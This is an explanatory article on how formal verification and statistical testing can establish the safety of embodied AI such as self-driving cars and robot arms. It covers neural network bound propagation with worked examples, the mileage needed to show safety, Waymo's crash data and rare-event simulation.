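# Formal Verification and Testing of Embodied AI: What Each Can Guarantee When a Neural Network Does the Seeing

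## What does it mean to prove or to test a machine that sees and moves?

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses the physical world and acts in it, as a self-driving car or a household robot does. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2025) defines such a system as an AI model plus a physical plant, which is the control engineer's term for the machinery that the model moves. Machinery can hurt people, so its makers need evidence that it is safe enough to use. The two main kinds of evidence come from formal verification and testing. Formal verification is a mathematical proof, usually by computer, that a property holds for every input in a stated set. Testing means running the system on finitely many inputs, in simulation or in the world, and judging what it did.

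Engineers used formal verification and testing on ordinary software long before neural networks could drive a car. Both methods run into problems when a neural network does the seeing, but for different reasons.

### A car that steers from a camera

DAVE-2, a neural network that steers a car, is small enough to describe in full. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) built it at the chipmaker NVIDIA and described it in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*. It takes the picture from one forward-facing camera and outputs a steering command, 1/r, where r is the radius of the turn in metres. Using 1/r avoids an infinite value when the car drives straight, because the command is then zero. The network has 9 layers and about 250,000 adjustable numbers. To collect training data, people drove for about 72 hours, mostly on roads in central New Jersey, while the car recorded video and the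 driver's steering. A training program then adjusted the network to bring its commands close to the human ones.

Traditionally, engineers have built self-driving cars as a chain of separate modules. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual order. Sensors deliver measurements, and a localization layer combines them with a stored map to work out where the car is. The perception module detects and classifies objects, marks the drivable area and estimates the positions and speeds of other road users. The planner uses this to compute a trajectory, and the controller converts it into commands for steering, throttle and brakes.

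This difference affects how the car can be checked. In a modular design, the perception network might estimate that the car is 40 centimetres left of the lane centre, and a tester can check that figure with a tape measure. DAVE-2 contains no such figure. Bojarski and colleagues say they cannot make a clean break between the parts of the network that extract image features and the parts that act as a controller. Because an end-to-end network goes straight from pixels to command, only the command can be checked from outside.

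People moved away from modular designs because these have their own problems. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a perception module may do well on detection scores that have little to do with good planning, and that the simplified picture it passes on can leave out information the planner needed. The survey also shows that modular and end-to-end designs are no longer clearly distinct. Most current end-to-end systems keep recognisable intermediate structure, such as a map of occupied space, and train all of it together towards the final driving plan. One well-known system, TransFuser, is classed as end-to-end in the survey and as modular in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025). The term "perception network" covers any network, in either kind of design, that turns raw sensor data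 into an estimate, a label or a command.

### What the network computes

A neural network is a formula, if a long one. Treat the camera image as a list of numbers, a₀. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before by weights, adds them up, adds a constant, and replaces any negative result by zero. In a slightly simplified version of the notation in *SART* (2026), a paper on network verification, layer k computes

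zₖ = Wₖ aₖ₋₁ + bₖ

aₖ = max(0, zₖ)

Here Wₖ is the table of weights and bₖ is the list of constants. The second line is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The last layer has no ReLU, and its result is the network's output f(x) for the input image x. Convolutional layers (DAVE-2 has five) also compute weighted sums but reuse the same few weights across the image.

For example, a unit might have two inputs, weights of 2 and −3, and a constant of 0.1. Inputs of 0.6 and 0.2 give 1.2 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, which the ReLU passes on unchanged. If the second input rises to 0.5, the sum drops to −0.2 and the unit outputs zero. Every ReLU can switch between passing on its sum and blocking it, and a network contains thousands or millions of them.

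All the network's weights are in a file and can be inspected, but no engineer wrote any line of that file to find a lane. Bojarski and colleagues never explicitly trained DAVE-2 to detect the outline of a road, yet when they displayed the activity of its early layers on a picture of an unpaved road, the outline was visible. On a picture of a forest, they found mostly noise.

### The two claims

Write X for a set of inputs and P for a property that the output should have. A proof establishes

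for all x in X, P holds for f(x)

whereas a series of n tests establishes

P held for f(x₁), f(x₂), …, f(xₙ)

and, strictly, nothing about any other input. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra put the point in 1969, in a line that Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, quote: "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." One failed test refutes the claim about all of X. A million passed tests do not establish it, although they may well make failures look rare, and how rare is a matter for statistics.

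Researchers usually write the property to be proved as a pair of conditions, one on the network's input and one on its output. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines a verifier as a tool that takes the network and this pair and returns either "true", or "false" with a counterexample, a concrete input that meets the first condition and breaks the second. In practice, a verifier may also run out of time before reaching either answer. The yearly contest described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) sets a time limit for every problem.

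For DAVE-2, one could define a property to prove using a single frame of a straight road. The input condition admits every image whose pixels each differ from that frame by at most one per cent. The output condition is that 1/r stays between −0.002 and 0.002, so that the car never turns more tightly than a circle of 500 metres radius. A proof would show that the output condition holds for every image in the set, which is far too large to test one by one. But all these images look like the original frame, so the set does not include the same road in the rain.

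NVIDIA's road test had the opposite strengths. On a typical drive from the company's office in Holmdel to Atlantic Highlands, the network steered about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road onto another. If each takeover lasted the six seconds NVIDIA assumed in its simulations, a person had to step in roughly every five minutes. The test used real roads, light and traffic, which nobody knows how to write down as a set X, but its result covers only the frames the camera recorded.

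Regulators rely heavily on this kind of evidence. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show through simulation, track testing and real-world trials that their systems are soundly designed and comply with traffic rules.

A "provable" claim is not always a claim about all inputs. He and colleagues write the strict ideal as "for every scenario s in the environment, the system is safe" and consider it impractical for a car that must cope with different cities, weather and other drivers. They want researchers to prove the weaker claim that the probability of failure, over the scenarios the environment actually produces, is below a chosen threshold. This bound can be based on sampled scenarios, and it permits some failures.

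### Saying what the car must do, and where

Both proofs and tests must start from a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do and under which conditions. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that looks simple: on seeing a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away. This requirement covers detecting the pedestrian in the sensor signal, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision, and engineers describe each of these in different terms. They may be able to prove that a planner stops ten feet short of every pedestrian on its list, but the proof doesn't cover a pedestrian whom the perception network missed, because that person is not on the list.

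The conditions matter as much as the demand. Carmakers call them the operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) follows the engineering body SAE in defining this as the operating conditions for which a driving automation system is specifically designed, which can include the weather, time of day, region and type of road. DAVE-2's domain would have to start with lane following, because Bojarski and colleagues discarded all training frames in which the driver was doing anything else. Leahy and colleagues note that roads are fairly structured and that the idea needs more work before it suits a home robot, for example.

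When a neural network steers a car, each output moves the car and so changes the next picture the network receives. This cycle is called a closed loop, and a program that sorts holiday photos doesn't have one. NVIDIA's team had to account for it in training. A network that learns only from good human driving will slowly drift off the road, because the recordings contain few examples of how to recover from a bad position. The team therefore added shifted and rotated images, each with a steering command that would return the car to its proper position within two seconds.

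Their simulator also ran in a closed loop. It took recorded video, altered each frame to approximate what the camera would have shown had the network been steering, fed the frame to the network, moved the virtual car accordingly and went on to the next frame. Whenever the car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator counted an intervention and put the car back. The recordings covered about three hours and 100 miles of driving. The test is sensible, but the altered frames are not quite realistic because the method treats everything below the horizon as flat ground, which distorts cars, poles and trees.

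Open-loop testing is easier and compares the network's planned path with the path a human took in a recording. Guan and colleagues warn that such scores often fail to measure whether a system recovers from its own mistakes. Proofs about single images have much the same limitation, because a steering error that is harmless in every frame can still add up over a few hundred frames and put the car in the wrong lane.

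### Where proof has a long record

A robot's controllers, planners and many of its estimators consist of explicit code or equations rather than learned components, and formal verification has a good record on them. Ladner and colleagues call the literature on verifying traditionally designed systems "wide and successful", but neural network verification an open problem. Work on robots has mostly addressed the parts that are easier to verify. Azaiez and colleagues examined 181 papers from 2007 to 2024 that apply formal methods to autonomous robots, and only 31 apply them to a part of the system that relies on machine learning or similar techniques. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice between symbolic and learned components as a compromise, because symbolic components, which follow explicit rules, are often easier to verify,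 while learned ones usually scale better.

A recent proof about a humanoid robot shows what success looks like on the explicit side. A robot of human size can do damage when it falls, so it needs a good estimate of its tilt, that is, of which way is down relative to its own body. Affeldt, Ishiguro and colleagues (2026), in *Formal verification of tilt estimation using the Rocq prover*, took an estimator that combines an accelerometer, a gyroscope and a velocity measurement, and checked part of its mathematics in Rocq, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. The estimator has two errors, z₁ for an intermediate estimate and z₂ for the final one, and a differential equation describes how both change over time. The proof relies on the quantity

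V = ‖z₁‖² / (2α₁) + ‖z₂‖² / (2γ)

where α₁ and γ are positive constants in the estimator's design. V is zero when both errors vanish and positive otherwise, and along every solution of the equation it never increases. With some further argument this yields the theorem: from any physically meaningful starting state, the errors converge to one of two points.

At one of these points the error is zero, and at the other the final estimate is exactly upside down. The estimator's designers also have a theorem that almost every starting state leads to the zero-error point, but Affeldt and colleagues have left machine-checking it for later. They note that correct tilt estimation depends on calibrated sensors and correct programs as well as on the mathematics, and their model sets the measured velocity and rotation equal to the true ones.

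Even so, this result covers infinitely many starting states, and no amount of testing could replace it. The proof was possible because an equation from physics links a robot's tilt to its accelerometer reading. Nobody has a comparable equation that gives the pixel values of a left bend for every road and every kind of light.

### Why researchers want both

The AI conference AAAI held a programme on this problem in 2026. *Call for Papers* (Ruchkin, 2025) announced it as a way to unite research communities that mostly work apart. The resulting article, *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026), names four difficulties. First, perception is imperfect. Low sun on a wet road may throw off the lane estimate, and every component that relies on that estimate then works with the wrong number. Second, people behave unpredictably, and no engineer can list everything a cyclist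 might do. Third, the surroundings change, so a learned component meets conditions that were not in its training data. Fourth, modules interact, so a small perception error and a slightly slow controller, each tolerable alone, could together make a car weave.

Zheng and colleagues think safety is hard to prove because "do not harm humans" is too vague to formalize, while individual pixels are precise but too low-level to express that requirement. They propose an intermediate, structured description of the scene that lists objects and their relations. They would then prove properties of each module under stated assumptions about neighbouring modules, since they regard a single proof from sensor to motion as computationally infeasible. In testing, they see systematically covering the scenarios that matter for safety as a bigger bottleneck than producing many scenarios.

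They want to join the two because each can correct the other. Tests find failures that formal reasoning alone is unlikely to catch, and monitors during operation can detect when an assumption behind a proof no longer holds. Engineers can then repair the assumption and prove the property again. At present, according to the article, the communities work with mismatched assumptions and descriptions. The article sets out an agenda and reports no experiments, so the benefit of joining the two is still a prediction.

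Farrell and colleagues describe a case that makes the forecast plausible. A debris-removal spacecraft has to use its camera to find a suitable grasping point on a drifting object, then take hold of it with a robotic arm without a collision. The team worked with 20 requirements, using Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and running monitors on the system in simulation and on a physical testbed. The monitors caught faults that the team had deliberately introduced. The experiments also showed that some requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation did not fit the limits of the physical hardware.

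## How much safety can testing alone show?

A short calculation shows how strongly a run of passed tests counts against frequent failures. Suppose a system fails in each trial with probability p, and no trial influences the next. It then passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a long run of passes would take a lot of luck. By convention, testers discard every p that would need luck with a chance of less than 5%. The largest p they have to keep satisfies

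(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 passes without a failure, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the system fails less than about 3 times in 1,000. Zhao, Salako and colleagues explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) that "95% confidence" means a system with a worse failure rate would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the whole test. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this system's failure rate is below that limit.

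A program usually makes the same mistake whenever it receives the same input, but we can still give it a failure probability because nobody can predict when that input will turn up. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* therefore applies the same probabilistic measures to software as to hardware. For the same reason, each kind of situation has to come up as often in the test as it does in real use. If a car passes 1,000 tests on sunny mornings, the results support a claim only about how it drives on sunny mornings.

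### Miles and deaths

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applies this calculation to cars. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. If one person died during the test, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US death rate since 2014 at around 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles, so the benchmark has not changed much.

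This only shows that the cars are not worse than people. Showing that they are better takes far more driving, because the tester has to tell two small numbers apart. With λ₀ for the human death rate and λ₁ for the car's true rate, Kalra and Paddock use

n = λ₁ · ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

The 1.645 limits the risk of reporting a nonexistent improvement to 5%, and the 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If the cars are 20% safer than people, n is about 11 billion miles. Because the gap between the two rates is squared, a smaller improvement takes far more miles to show, and n rises to 215 billion miles if the cars are only 5% safer.

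| Goal of the test | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the rate is no worse than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The middle row is based on the number of events a tester has to see to measure a rate to within 20%, which is about (1.96/0.2)² = 96. It takes a long time for 96 deaths to accumulate. Injuries and crashes are more frequent, so their rates are much more practical to measure.

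Kalra and Paddock consider even these figures optimistic, because the figures are based on a fixed and exactly known fatality rate for human drivers. That rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Safer roads also require longer tests. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) cites a calculation for an interstate with one fatal accident per 662 million kilometres, where showing an improvement would take about 6.62 billion test kilometres.

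### Ultra-low failure rates, and the Bayesian reply

Butler and Finelli had already made this argument at NASA in 1993, about software on which lives depend, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. The threshold for large-scale deployment of aircraft is 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour, according to He and colleagues. By the rule above, a test would need 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take a thousand aircraft flying nonstop about 340 years.

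Butler and Finelli also considered two ways to reduce the testing needed. The first is to extrapolate from a program's falling failure rate as programmers fix it, but they found that this still requires excessive testing. Zhao and colleagues reject a similar method for self-driving cars, which would base safety claims on the declining number of times a human driver has to take over. Butler and Finelli's second approach is to have several teams write the same program separately and let the versions outvote a faulty one. This helps only to the extent that the versions fail independently, and testers cannot confirm independence at such low failure rates either.

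Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion in the same year: failure-free operation alone cannot give enough confidence in "ultra-high reliability". That leaves room for other kinds of evidence, and Zhao and colleagues, including Strigini, try to count evidence from before the road test. For example, an assessor might already have some confidence in a car because engineers have verified a simple backup system that brings it to a safe stop, or because the car did well in simulation.

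In Bayesian statistics, the assessor states a degree of belief before the test and then updates it with the results. This normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few assessors have grounds for that much detail. When the test produces few or no failures, the assumptions they made to fill in the prior can determine the result.

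The method that Zhao and colleagues propose, conservative Bayesian inference, needs less. The assessor states the probability θ that the car already meets an engineering goal ε, together with a lowest failure rate that no car could beat. The calculation then considers every prior that fits these statements and uses the least favourable one. After n miles without a death, the assessor's confidence that the death rate is below p is at least

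θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The human rate is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If the goal for the car is a rate a hundred times lower, an assessor who starts out 90% sure that the car meets it needs about 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that the car's death rate is no higher than the human rate. An assessor who starts out 50% sure needs about 273 million miles, nearly the same as in the classical calculation, and one who starts out 10% sure needs about 477 million.

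A death during the test greatly increases the number of miles needed. Suppose the lowest possible rate is 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, Zhao and colleagues' illustrative value. After one death, the assessor who began at 90% needs about 1.6 billion miles. Under the least favourable prior, a good car is now almost perfect, so a death is strong evidence of a bad one.

Prior evidence can therefore shorten the test considerably if someone can justify the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how many similar systems, after similar verification, proved free of safety faults in long use. That is a reasonable starting point for a simple braking backup, but large neural networks have a much shorter track record.

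### What the robotaxi record shows

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Its successor, Waymo, runs a driverless taxi service. Waymo's *Safety Impact* page reports 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. About a third of these miles were driven in 2026, since *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives a total of 170.7 million through the end of 2025.

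Waymo compares its crashes with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance. The human rates come from police records in the counties where it operates, exclude freeways, and are weighted towards the areas where its cars drive most. Waymo also adjusts the human injury rate for crashes not reported to the police, which a federal estimate puts at 32% of injury crashes. The crash counts below are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals come from an exact Poisson calculation that takes the human figure as known.

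| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

These effects are large, and chance doesn't explain them. The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

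Waymo has an interest in the result, but it publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation, and its researchers have put the method through peer review. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises their first comparison, which covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported ones. A later comparison covered 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction at intersections.

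Insurance claims are a second way to compare safety, and they don't depend on whether a driver called the police. In *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues used claims to assess 25.3 million Waymo miles and found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers in general. Compared with people driving recent car models, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the age of the human-driven cars explains little of the difference.

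*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, is a more independent check. Its researchers went through 736 crash reports from several companies and kept the 22% that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company publishes its driverless mileage. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 such crashes, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. With so few crashes, chance alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 59% to 75%. For injury crashes the reduction was 81%, close to Waymo's own figure.

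Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths, and it counts deaths together with serious injuries. Its mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles only by coincidence. They assume a test without any deaths and use a national death rate that includes freeways and motorcycles. They also count people killed, whereas Waymo counts its own vehicles in crashes.

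The number of miles needed to show that the cars reduce deaths depends on how much safer they are. If they cut deaths by 80%, roughly in line with the injury figures, an exact calculation puts the distance needed to show this against the national rate at about 580 million miles. At its early 2026 pace of close to 200 million miles a year, Waymo would reach that total in under two years. Showing a 20% cut would take it more than fifty years.

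### What the sum takes for granted

All these calculations treat the failure rate as constant and the miles as independent, and neither is quite true.

Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because, it explains, splitting them up would weaken the statistics. This is reasonable for estimating how many crashes the service has prevented so far, but a new release could have a fault that earlier ones didn't. If Waymo replaced its software every month and counted only the current version's miles, it would have about 17 million. Even with no deaths, those miles would only support an upper limit of 18 deaths per 100 million miles, about 16 times the human rate. Waymo decides whether a release is safe enough using a safety case rather than its crash record. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

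Zhao and colleagues partly defend the assumption of a constant failure rate. If a simple backup system prevents most accidents and stays the same, the car's overall failure rate may stay nearly constant even as its neural networks change. For bigger changes, they link the failure rates before and after with a joint prior, so that miles driven before the change count only in part.

A fleet's record in a new city may also cover too few miles to show that it is safer than human drivers. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for both Los Angeles and Atlanta. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about 10 such crashes over the same 67 million miles, and a fleet no safer than they are would have had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of having none. Human drivers would have had only about 1.9 over the 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, so a fleet no safer than they are would still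 have had a 15% chance of having none. IIHS also found large differences between cities, from a 76% reduction in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

Trials may also depend on one another. Every car in a fleet may run the same software and so share the same flaws. A thousand trips through the same junction in the same weather provide little more evidence than the first few. As a crude illustration, if trials come in batches of ten that always pass or fail together, 1,000 trials count as 100, and the bound rises from 0.3% to 3%.

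### Fifty trials with a robot arm

Researchers usually run few trials on robot arms, presumably because someone has to reset the objects after each one. This limits the reliability they can show, even though arms fail far more often than cars crash, which should make their failure rates easier to estimate. Suppose an arm picks up a cup 50 times out of 50. If R is its true success rate, solving R⁵⁰ = 0.05 gives R = 0.942, so the test shows a reliability of only about 94% at 95% confidence. With 45 successes out of 50, it shows about 80%.

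Many recent robot arms are controlled by a vision-language-action policy, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Moo Jin Kim and colleagues tested OpenVLA, an influential open model from 2024, on 17 tasks with one robot, running 10 trials of each, and on 12 tasks with another, running 5 trials of each. At 95% confidence, ten successes out of ten show only that the robot's reliability on that task is at least 74%, and five out of five that it is at least 55%. Pooling the trials reduces the uncertainty but gives an average over tasks that the researchers picked.

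Small numbers of trials also make it hard to rank policies. If one policy succeeds in 45 of 50 trials and another in 40 of 50, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +24 percentage points, so the second policy may well be better.

A robot arm needs 299 successes in a row to support a claim of 99% reliability, which takes about ten hours at two minutes per trial. A claim of 99.9% needs 2,995 successes, or about a hundred hours. That is laborious but feasible, unlike driving 11 billion miles. The trials also have to vary as much as the arm's real work does, because 299 attempts with the same cup in the same spot are hardly independent.

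### Making rare crashes common

Simulation is the obvious way to get more test miles, but most miles in an ordinary simulator are uneventful. Nearly all the data therefore contain almost no information about the events that matter, a problem researchers call the "curse of rarity." Rare-event simulation addresses this by deliberately making dangerous situations common, then correcting the results for their increased frequency.

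Let P(s) be the probability of scenario s in real traffic, and let f(s) be 1 if the car crashes in it and 0 if not. The crash rate is the average of f under P. The tester draws n scenarios from a more dangerous distribution Q instead and calculates

crash rate ≈ (1/n) · Σ f(sᵢ) · P(sᵢ)/Q(sᵢ)

The estimate weights each crash by how often its scenario occurs in real traffic divided by how often it occurs under Q. Suppose another car cuts in sharply on one drive in 100,000, and the car under test crashes in a tenth of these cases. Its crash rate is then one in a million drives. Measuring that rate to within 20% takes 96 crashes, which would require 96 million simulated drives if cut-ins were as rare as in real traffic. If the simulator stages a cut-in on every second drive, it produces 96 crashes in about 1,900 drives. Each crash has a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002, so the estimated crash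 rate is still one in a million.

The saving is real, but the estimate still depends on P. If drivers cut in three times as often as the traffic model assumes, the estimate is three times too low, and running more simulated drives won't reveal the error. Q also has to include every kind of crash. If the simulator never puts a fallen ladder on the road, crashes into ladders add nothing to the estimate, however often they happen in reality. Simulated camera images may also differ from real ones, which is a separate problem.

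In a well-known version of the method, published in *Nature* in 2023, Shuo Feng and colleagues trained simulated drivers to make dangerous moves at critical moments, leaving uneventful stretches out of the training data. They then tested a real car on a track while it reacted to these virtual vehicles, and reported that this was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing.

*TeraSim* (2025) describes a newer simulator that generates whole traffic environments and estimates crash rates in them. In about 6,000 test runs, the planner of the open-source driving system Autoware Universe crashed 4.16 times per 1,000 miles, roughly 2,000 times the rate given for an average human driver. Because the planner crashed so often, about once every 240 miles, the result doesn't show how well the simulator would measure a good driver, whose crashes are rare. The simulator also gave the planner the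 true positions of surrounding objects and states of traffic lights, so the crash rate doesn't include the effect of perception errors.

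## How is a property of a neural network proved?

To prove a property for a set of inputs, a verifier computes a range that contains every output the network can produce from them. If every value in that range is acceptable, the property holds. It is hard to compute a range narrow enough to be useful, and a network with two inputs is enough to show why.

### A network small enough to verify by hand

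Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1. They feed two ReLU units, which receive the sums

z₁ = x₁ + x₂

z₂ = x₁ − x₂

The output is y = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂), and the property to prove is that y stays below 2.5.

Interval arithmetic, the simplest method, tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. Both z₁ and z₂ lie between −2 and 2. A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each unit outputs a value between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. The upper bound of 4 is too loose to prove the limit of 2.5.

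The bound is too high because interval arithmetic treats the two units as independent, although they share their inputs. Both units can output 2 only if x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both equal 2. That requires x₁ = 2, which is outside the permitted range.

It works better to carry formulas through the network instead of numbers. The graph of a ReLU has a bend at zero. A straight line from its left end, at (−2, 0), to its right end, at (2, 2), never runs below it, so for every z between −2 and 2

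ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + 1

This line and the two arms of the ReLU enclose a triangle, hence the name "triangle relaxation". Applied to both units, it gives

y ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

Here x₂ has cancelled out. The bound has improved from 4 to 3, but it is still above 2.5.

The remaining error comes from the bend, and treating the two sides of the bend separately removes it. A unit either passes on its sum or outputs zero, and in each case it is linear, so it needs no approximation. With two units, there are four combinations of these cases.

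| z₁ | z₂ | Output y | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or more | 0 or more | 2x₁ | 2 |
| 0 or more | 0 or less | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| 0 or less | 0 or more | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| 0 or less | 0 or less | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum is 2, which the network reaches at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, for example. So the property "y stays below 2.5" is true, but proving it requires splitting the units into cases.

### Bound propagation

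Verifiers for larger networks automate these steps. Computing, layer by layer, a range that the output cannot leave is called bound propagation, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, set out its main formulas. Suppose the inputs of a layer with weights W and constants b lie between l and u. Write W⁺ for the table of weights with every negative entry set to zero, and W⁻ for the table with every positive entry set to zero. The layer's sums then lie between

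W⁺l + W⁻u + b and W⁺u + W⁻l + b

because a negative weight makes the sum smallest when its input is largest. The ReLU then replaces any negative end of the range by zero, and the next layer starts from the result.

Interval propagation takes very little compute, but its overestimates compound as the network gets deeper. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided a verifier's work between two graphics processors. To reduce communication between the processors, they computed some of the ranges inside the network with intervals instead of a tighter method. In networks with four layers of 256 units, this shifted the final bounds by between 2.5 and 5.6. In a network with six layers, it shifted the bounds by at least 750, making them useless.

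CROWN, a method from 2018, generalises the triangle argument. It works backwards from the output, which is a weighted sum of the last ReLU units. It replaces each of these units by a straight line, writes the line in terms of the layer before, and repeats this until only the network's inputs are left. For a unit whose sum z lies between a negative l and a positive u, the lines are

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

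where λ can be any number from 0 to 1. To bound the output from above, CROWN uses the upper line for units with a positive weight and the lower line for units with a negative one. A unit whose sum cannot change sign needs no approximation, since it always passes the sum on or always blocks it. The result is one linear formula,

f(x) ≤ Ax + c

and its highest value is easy to find: set each input to the top of its range if its coefficient in A is positive, and to the bottom if it is negative. On the small network, CROWN's formula is x₁ + 2.

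Any λ between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line, but some give much tighter bounds than others. With the same λ for both units, the small network's output is at least λz₁ + λz₂ = 2λx₁, which can be as low as −2λ. λ = 1 gives a lower bound of −2, and λ = 0 gives the exact answer, 0. In a large network the best slope differs from unit to unit, so the extension α-CROWN gives each unit its own slope and improves the slopes with gradient steps, much as training improves weights. If this search stops early, the bound is still valid but looser than it could be.

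Optimising the slopes doesn't tighten the upper bound on y, though, because the upper line's slope is fixed. The bound stays at 3, and the verifier still has to split.

### Splitting, and exact encodings

A network with 300 ReLU units has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so no computer can check them all. Branch and bound avoids most of them. The verifier splits one unit into its two cases, bounds the output in each, and splits again only where the bound is still too loose.

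On the small network, the verifier might split z₁ first. Where z₁ is negative, the first unit outputs 0 and the second at most 2, so this branch needs no further splitting. Where z₁ is positive, the output is z₁ + ReLU(z₂), and the triangle still gives a bound of 3. The verifier then splits z₂ within this branch and gets a bound of 2 in both halves. It has checked three pieces instead of four. In a large network, finishing a branch after only a few splits can avoid a huge number of cases.

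The conditions that define a branch can also tighten its bound, which is the idea behind β-CROWN. In a branch where z ≤ 0, −βz is never negative for any β ≥ 0, so adding it to an upper bound leaves the bound valid. A well-chosen β can lower the bound's highest value over the input range. Because β-CROWN needs only matrix multiplications, a graphics processor can bound thousands of branches at once. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines all these techniques and won the 2026 competition.

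A verifier can also split the inputs. If it cuts the range of x₂ into four equal slices, the sums z₁ and z₂ vary less within each slice and the straight lines fit the ReLUs more closely. The triangle bounds on the four slices are 2.4, 2.3, 2.3 and 2.4, which prove the property without any ReLU splits. Splitting inputs suits networks with few inputs and is less suited to those that take camera images, which have thousands of pixels.

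Another approach is to hand the whole problem to a general-purpose solver. The user writes down the network, the permitted inputs and the forbidden output, here y ≥ 2.5, as one list of constraints, and the solver looks for values that satisfy all of them. If there are none, the property holds, and any solution it finds is a counterexample. Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) accept logical conditions alongside arithmetic, so a ReLU with input z and output a becomes "if z ≥ 0 then a = z, otherwise a = 0". Mixed-integer solvers need an extra variable b for each ReLU, which must be 0 or 1:

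a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ z + M(1 − b), a ≤ Mb

Here M is an upper bound on the absolute value of z, and on the small network it can be 2. Setting b = 1 forces a to equal z, and setting b = 0 forces a to be zero. If the solver temporarily allows b to be a fraction, the constraints reduce to a ≤ z/2 + 1, a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z, which define the same triangle as before. Mixed-integer solvers use this relaxation and then branch on b, so they resemble branch and bound more than the notation suggests.

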